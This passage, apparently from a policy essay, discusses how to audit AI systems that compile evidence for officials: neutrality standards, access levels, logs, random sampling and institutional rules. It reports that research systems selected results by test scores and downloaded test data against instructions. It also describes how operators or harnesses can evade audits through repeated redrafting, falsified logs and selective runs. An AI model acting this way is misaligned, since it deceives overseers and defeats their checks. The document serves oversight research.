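Supporters argue that a government has a duty to choose its own tools carefully. Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025) quotes the order as saying that officials should hesitate to regulate private AI but must not buy models that sacrifice accuracy to ideology. Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, shares the aim but criticizes the enforcement, because vendors can evaluate themselves and agencies need to change existing contracts only where practicable. She also argues that the government has kept expanding its use of xAI's Grok despite evidence that the model is neither objective nor neutral.

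Other critics object to the standard itself. Baker Botts' *GSA's new AI clause*, written about an earlier draft, warned that the definition of ideological content is subjective and might cover a company's tests for demographic bias. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that a contractors' coalition told the GSA that its members "cannot as a general matter guarantee model neutrality".

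The final wording satisfied some of them. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology says in *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) that it leaves less opportunity for political weaponization. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation supports testing for bias but worries that officials could label any content they dislike "ideological".

I find the vagueness more worrying than the aim. An agency could reject any of the four mentoring summaries under these rules, and the vendor couldn't tell beforehand which one the agency would accept. The GSA clause also generally excludes AI that contractors use only internally, so it usually wouldn't cover a consultancy that drafts a report with its own AI. Most of the public cases described earlier involved such reports.

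### Findings that survive a change of standard

Some findings should trouble an auditor under any of the four standards. The clearest example is a statement that contradicts its source, such as a claim that one of the trials found a benefit when it did not.

Unequal treatment of mirrored inputs is nearly as robust a sign of slant. The standards of fidelity, equal space and strength of evidence all require a system to treat reversed results alike if the studies' methods are the same. But a good forecaster may have reason to reach conclusions that don't mirror each other. Suppose one mentoring scheme in five works, and the evidence is four times as likely if this scheme works as if it doesn't. The chance that it works rises from 20% to 50%. If the evidence favours failure just as strongly, the chance falls from 20% to about 6%. The system is about 94% confident that the scheme fails in one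 case and only 50% confident that it works in the other, although it has treated the evidence even-handedly.

The auditor can allow for this by asking the system for a probability before and after it sees the studies, then comparing the odds. In this example, the odds change by a factor of four in either direction, from 1:4 to 1:1 or from 1:4 to 1:16. Igoe and colleagues use the logarithm of this factor to measure how much weight a model gives each piece of evidence. If the factors differ, there should be a good reason, such as journals' preference for positive results.

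An auditor can also identify departures from a plan despite disagreement over what is neutral, because the plan sets the standard in advance. If the region asked for a summary that weights studies by strength and the system counted them instead, the auditor can object without deciding which method is better. A departure may still be innocent. Wang and colleagues describe a trial of protection against a parasitic disease whose researchers had planned to use a blood test, found it unreliable and relied on a skin test instead. The reviewers rated the risk of selective reporting as high, even though the researchers had explained the change. If there are enough departures, the auditor can use the sign test to check whether they favor one side more often than chance would explain. The plan could also be slanted, so both sides should see it before the work starts.

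Whether other findings count as slant depends on the standard of neutrality. The uneven coverage of parties in parliamentary summaries and the shortage of centrist news are slants only if each group deserved proportional coverage. Even the two missing wage subsidy studies are not a fault if the standard is fidelity to sources, since the system accurately summarized everything it could read.

### What would settle the rest

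An experiment could compare how the standards affect readers' judgment. Researchers would choose policy questions that large trials have recently answered and recruit officials who don't know the results. Each official would read a summary of the earlier studies, written to a randomly assigned standard, and estimate the chance that the policy works. The researchers would then use Brier scores to compare the accuracy of the estimates under each standard. They should choose the questions without regard to whether the earlier weak studies turned out to be right, because the selection could otherwise favor one standard.

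Researchers could also test evidence grades by checking whether highly graded findings hold up in later trials much more often than low-graded ones. If they do, the grades deserve their influence. Running this test separately for each policy area would help answer a question that Nesta leaves open, whether social care and education need different hierarchies.

Neither experiment can determine what a day of attendance is worth. For questions like that, the client should state in the contract which standard the pack must meet and who bears the burden of proof. People may still dispute that choice, but they will be arguing with the client instead of trying to infer the choice from the compiling system's wording.

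## The dispute over what auditors must be able to see

A contract can specify which standard of neutrality an evidence pack must meet, but someone still has to check that it does. One view is that an auditor needs only the pack, because that is what the minister reads, and if its conclusion is lopsided, it hardly matters how the system got there. The auditor also then needs no help from the *operator*, the company or department that runs the compiling system. The other view is that slant consists largely of what a system tried and discarded, so an auditor who sees only what it kept will usually miss it.

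The two sides are partly answering different questions. The minister, who is deciding whether to stop the wage subsidy, needs to know that 15 of the 20 reasonable specifications reach the break-even line, but doesn't need to know why the system reported one that falls short. The client needs to know whether the system chose that specification because of its result in order to decide whether to trust the system with the next pack.

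### What each level of access allows

| What the auditor has | What the auditor can conclude | What the auditor still can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence pack | Whether the figures are consistent, the cited sources support the claims, and the verdict fits the interval | Which studies and analyses the system discarded |
| Data and code as well | Whether 3.6 follows from the system's choices, and where it falls among the alternatives | Whether the system had seen the alternatives before it chose |
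| Full working record as well | How many models the system fitted, and whether it adopted the dropout rule before or after an unwelcome estimate | Anything missing from the log |
| The system itself | Whether it treats favourable and unfavourable studies alike in repeated tests | What it did in this pack, if it behaves differently under test |

The last level doesn't always include the others, since a vendor may let auditors query a system without giving them any logs. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that this *black-box access*, in which auditors see only a system's outputs, should be the minimum, because it gives concrete evidence about the particular system and auditors can easily repeat their queries. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper and colleagues (2024) argue that auditors need more, because access to a model's internal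 workings allows stronger tests, and access to its documentation, training data and internal evaluations helps auditors choose what to test. They also want auditors to disclose what access they had, since readers need to know this to interpret the results.

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, measured how much more accurately an AI auditor detects faults when it has a project's logs and code as well as the finished paper. The projects came from two AI systems that carry out machine learning research. For each of four kinds of fault, the auditor judged 200 projects, half of them faulty. It was right 51% of the time with the paper alone, which is about chance, and 74% of the time with the logs and code as well.

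The fault closest to slant was reporting only the runs that had done best on the test data. The auditor caught 32% of these cases from the paper alone and 67% with the logs and code, while its false positive rate rose only from 25% to 27%. The auditor received the logs and code together, so we can't tell which helped more.

Across all four faults, the auditor with full records caught 78% of the faulty projects but also flagged 30% of the sound ones. At those rates, if one pack in 20 were slanted, only about one flag in eight would be right. The auditor was a Google model from spring 2025, and a current model would presumably do better.

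Luo and colleagues had access to the systems themselves, so they could find out why the systems chose the runs they did. They gave each system's selection step five candidate projects, then reversed the projects' test scores and left the training results unchanged. Before the reversal, one system picked the project with the best training results 82% of the time and never picked the one with the worst. Afterward, it picked the best 31.5% of the time and the worst 49% of the time. A log would have recorded which project the system chose, but changing the scores showed that the system was basing its choice on them.

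### Reviewers with and without an audit agent

Full logs are often far too long for a person to read. *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system that saves every query, result and code version in an organized record. A separate AI, the audit agent, can search this record and answer a reviewer's questions about it.

In a test of the arrangement, eight machine learning researchers each had an hour to find errors in the same AI-written paper, which contained 36 planted errors, none of them easy to spot. Four reviewers had the paper and the code. The other four also had the saved record and an audit agent. Those with the agent found an average of 3.5 planted errors each, while those without it found one between them, an average of 0.25 each.

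The difference is large, but the study had only eight people. If access made no difference, a perfect separation of the two groups would still happen by chance about 3% of the time. The group without the agent was also told not to use any AI tools, so the study compares people who had both AI and the record with people who had neither. A third group with an AI assistant and only the paper and code would show how much the record contributed. Even the reviewers with the agent missed about nine in ten of the planted errors.

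An automated test separates the two better. Queen and colleagues took 50 claims from one of the system's final reports and corrupted 25 of them, for instance by changing a number, inflating an effect or removing a stated limitation. They repeated this with five different selections of claims. They scored the auditor, GPT-5.6-Sol, by F1, which combines the share of its flags that were right with the share of corrupted claims it flagged, and has a maximum of 1. The auditor scored 0.965 with the record and 0.268 with only the report.

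The second score is lower than the 0.67 the auditor would have got by flagging everything. Part of the gap may reflect sensible caution, because the auditor could also answer "uncertain", which counted as a miss.

The organization of the record also mattered. The same auditor did worse on the records of two other research systems. In one case, someone had removed from the report a warning that the system had chosen and evaluated a model on the same data. The evidence was scattered across separate experiments in the record, and all three audits that covered this claim missed it. An operator could therefore hand over the full record and still leave the auditor little chance of finding the important evidence.

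In both tests, the record was accurate and only the report was wrong. An audit agent also found a fault that nobody had planted. It traced some suspicious predictions to the round in which the research system had downloaded test data against its instructions.

### When the operator expects the audit

None of these systems had adjusted its work to get past the auditor. Suppose a client runs the same automatic check on every pack, and the check flags 70% of slanted ones. If the operator can run it too, it can redo a slanted draft that fails. If each version has an independent 30% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 83% with five versions and 97% with ten. The check still flags 70% of slanted drafts, but the client now sees almost no flagged packs, and a pass is hardly evidence that a pack is free of slant.

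A system can become tuned to an audit's checks without anyone intending it. A developer who trains the system on past audit results will favour whatever passes, and so will a client who returns every flagged pack for correction. Some revisions will remove the slant, while others will remove only the sign of it that the check detects. Publishing a check does less harm if the only way to pass it is to improve the pack. For example, if the auditor checks whether the pack includes every study on a librarian's list, the operator has to include those studies to pass.

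The client can also limit the operator's freedom to adjust the work by fixing a plan in advance. Vaccaro (2026) argues in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* that such plans are needed because researchers can vary the model, prompt and settings until they get the result they want.

*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes that researchers settle their procedure using current models, commit to it publicly, and then run the real analysis on the first eligible model released afterwards, so they can't tune their prompts to it. This reduced manipulation but did not prevent it. On four of six later models, at least one manipulated set-up still produced its intended result. An auditor could similarly check packs with a model released after the operator delivered them.

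### Drawing the sample in secret

Suppose a pack makes 200 claims, of which 10 are tilted towards the same side. An auditor who always checks the 30 most prominent claims will find none of the ten if the operator keeps the tilt out of those 30, however many packs the auditor checks. If the auditor instead draws 30 claims at random after delivery, the chance of missing all ten is

C(190, 30) / C(200, 30) ≈ 0.19

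The auditor will therefore draw at least one tilted claim from about 81% of such packs. Drawing 51 claims instead of 30 would cut the chance of missing all ten to just under 5%. With a new draw of 30 from each of three such packs, the chance of missing every tilted claim would be less than 1%.

The operator can know the method, the sample size and the standard, as long as nobody can predict which items will be sampled. Someone independent of the operator should draw the sample, and only after the pack is final.

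The 19% figure holds only if the auditor recognizes every tilted claim in the sample. If the auditor recognizes only 60% of them, the chance of finding none rises to about 38%. An operator could also tilt fewer claims. With three tilted claims, a random sample of 30 misses all of them 61% of the time, and three may be enough if the decision depends on them. The auditor should therefore always check the claims behind the verdict and draw the random sample from the rest.

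If ten claims in the pack are tilted, a draw of 30 contains 1.5 of them on average. That is far too few to show a consistent direction, but finding one is a reason to audit the whole pack.

Sampling a pack's claims also can't reveal what the pack leaves out, such as the two paywalled studies. To find omissions, the auditor can sample from the librarian's list instead. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, points out that financial auditors treat these as separate checks, for *occurrence* (recorded events really happened) and *completeness* (the record includes every event).

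### Logs that the audited system writes

Completeness is the harder of the two to establish for a working record, because the audited system usually writes it. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined 16 frameworks for running AI agents. In all of them, only the *harness*, the software that passes messages between the model and its tools, wrote the record.

Such records can have gaps even when nobody is cheating. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts only one tool request at a time. If the model sent several together, the harness rejected them and recorded neither the requests nor the rejection. For this or a similar reason, its records lacked tool requests in 19 of 28 runs with one model and gave no sign that anything was missing.

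Some logs use a *hash chain*, in which each entry includes a code calculated from the one before, so that a later edit breaks the chain. This protects entries only after they are written. Dai and colleagues made a harness falsify its log as it ran, leaving out a reply in 14 runs and inventing a sentence in 14 others. All 28 logs passed the hash-chain check. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes a tamper-evident logging system for AI agents, states that the system protects the events it records but does not guarantee that every event reaches it.

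Careful reading is a poor substitute. When Dai and colleagues altered one passage in each of 115 logs, one AI reader flagged 49% of the altered logs and 5% of the originals. Another flagged 85% of the altered logs, but also 42% of the originals. Groups of three people, deciding by majority, flagged 37% of the altered logs and 10% of the originals.

Checking the log against a second record worked much better. The researchers kept a ledger outside the harness of everything that passed between the harness and the model, and a program checked the ledger and the log against each other. On one set of runs, with the rules fixed beforehand, this caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered logs. The ledger also matched the model provider's stored copy of every call, so a provider's records might serve the same purpose.

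Records can also agree with one another and all be wrong. Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, tested an automatic check that traces each reported number to its source. The check flagged all 49 cases in which the report, the results file and the log conflicted, but none of the 25 in which all three contained the same wrong result. An AI auditor that also read the code flagged 23 of those 25, usually by working out the answer independently. It also flagged 12 of 74 cases thought to be clean, and 8 of those 12 had real faults. The programs were short, so an AI auditor may do worse on a full evidence pack.

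An operator could also hide slant by running the compiling system ten times and handing over a complete and accurate record of only the run with the most convenient answer. Zhao recommends writing down four things before anyone examines the records: the policy, the actions and period it covers, the records that would settle the matter and who writes them, and the rule for deciding.

For the wage subsidy, the operator might claim that no run of the system between 1 and 14 March fitted a specification outside version 3 of the plan. The auditor would compare the system's log with the model provider's record for the operator's whole account. A single extra specification would contradict the claim. To support the claim, the auditor would also need evidence that no analysis could have bypassed the provider's record. If a necessary record is missing, Zhao would have the auditor call the claim undecidable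 and name the missing record.

### What institutions ask for

Under most current guidance, authors should disclose their use of AI but don't have to keep records that an outsider could check. The most detailed rules for evidence summaries come from medicine and related fields. *Position statement on artificial intelligence (AI) use in evidence synthesis* (Flemyng et al., 2025) sets out the joint position of Cochrane and three other organizations that publish systematic reviews. It builds on RAISE, a set of recommendations for the responsible use of AI in evidence synthesis.

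Authors remain responsible for the whole review. When they write the protocol, the plan for the review, they should decide how to use AI. They should report any AI that makes or suggests judgements, giving the tool's name, version and date, its purpose, the evidence that it is suitable, its known limitations and any interest they have in it. "Wherever possible and practical", they should also publish the prompts, outputs, data and code. Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence and Canada's Drug Agency also emphasize transparency, according to *Evaluating AI Performance in Systematic Literature Reviews for HEOR*.

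A protocol and published prompts would expose many of the choices in the wage subsidy pack, including the dropout rule. But the joint statement doesn't call for a log of every search and discarded analysis, and the authors decide what is practical to publish.

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically, starting on 2 December 2027 for some uses and on 2 August 2028 for others. Zhao notes that the article doesn't specify which records would settle a given claim. Whether a system counts as high-risk depends on its use, and many systems that only summarize evidence for officials may fall outside the rule.

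Britain, Germany and Switzerland each have a public register of AI tools that their governments have developed or bought, but AlgorithmWatch found that the registers contain little information about how the tools influence decisions. Officials' prompts would help, since they can show what answer an official wanted. New Scientist obtained a British minister's ChatGPT prompts through a freedom of information request, but the government rejected later requests for broader lists as "vexatious". When AlgorithmWatch asked for the German digital minister's prompts, his ministry replied that he had not used chatbots in that role, although he had told the newspaper Die Zeit that he often used one for an hour or two a day to structure his thoughts.

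### Cost, confidentiality and privacy

Most of the burden of full records is in reading them. Queen and colleagues say that checking tens of thousands of lines of code by hand would defeat the purpose of handing research to an AI. Their audit agents reduce that work, although they acknowledge that the whole system is expensive to run. A client can reduce the work further by having operators keep a record for every pack, then opening only the records of packs selected for a deep audit.

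Vendors also worry about confidentiality. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* warns that overly broad access can undermine a company's competitive advantage or help attackers find weaknesses. This objection applies more strongly to a model's internal workings than to the working record of a wage subsidy pack, which mainly shows the system's searches and analyses. But the record may contain copies of paywalled studies. *Responsible Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Rapid Reviews* tells researchers to check that they may lawfully upload material to an AI tool, and an operator would need to make a similar check before giving copies to an auditor.

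Privacy is harder to protect, because a log may contain participants' employment histories or an official's half-formed questions. Officials who expect logs to be published may also switch to private accounts that leave no official record. Zhao suggests that the second record should contain only what the decision rule requires, with limits on who can see it and for how long. *Agent Flight Recorder* encrypts the contents of each event by default and allows events to be disclosed individually. The auditor should choose which events to open, since an operator could again leave out the discarded analyses.
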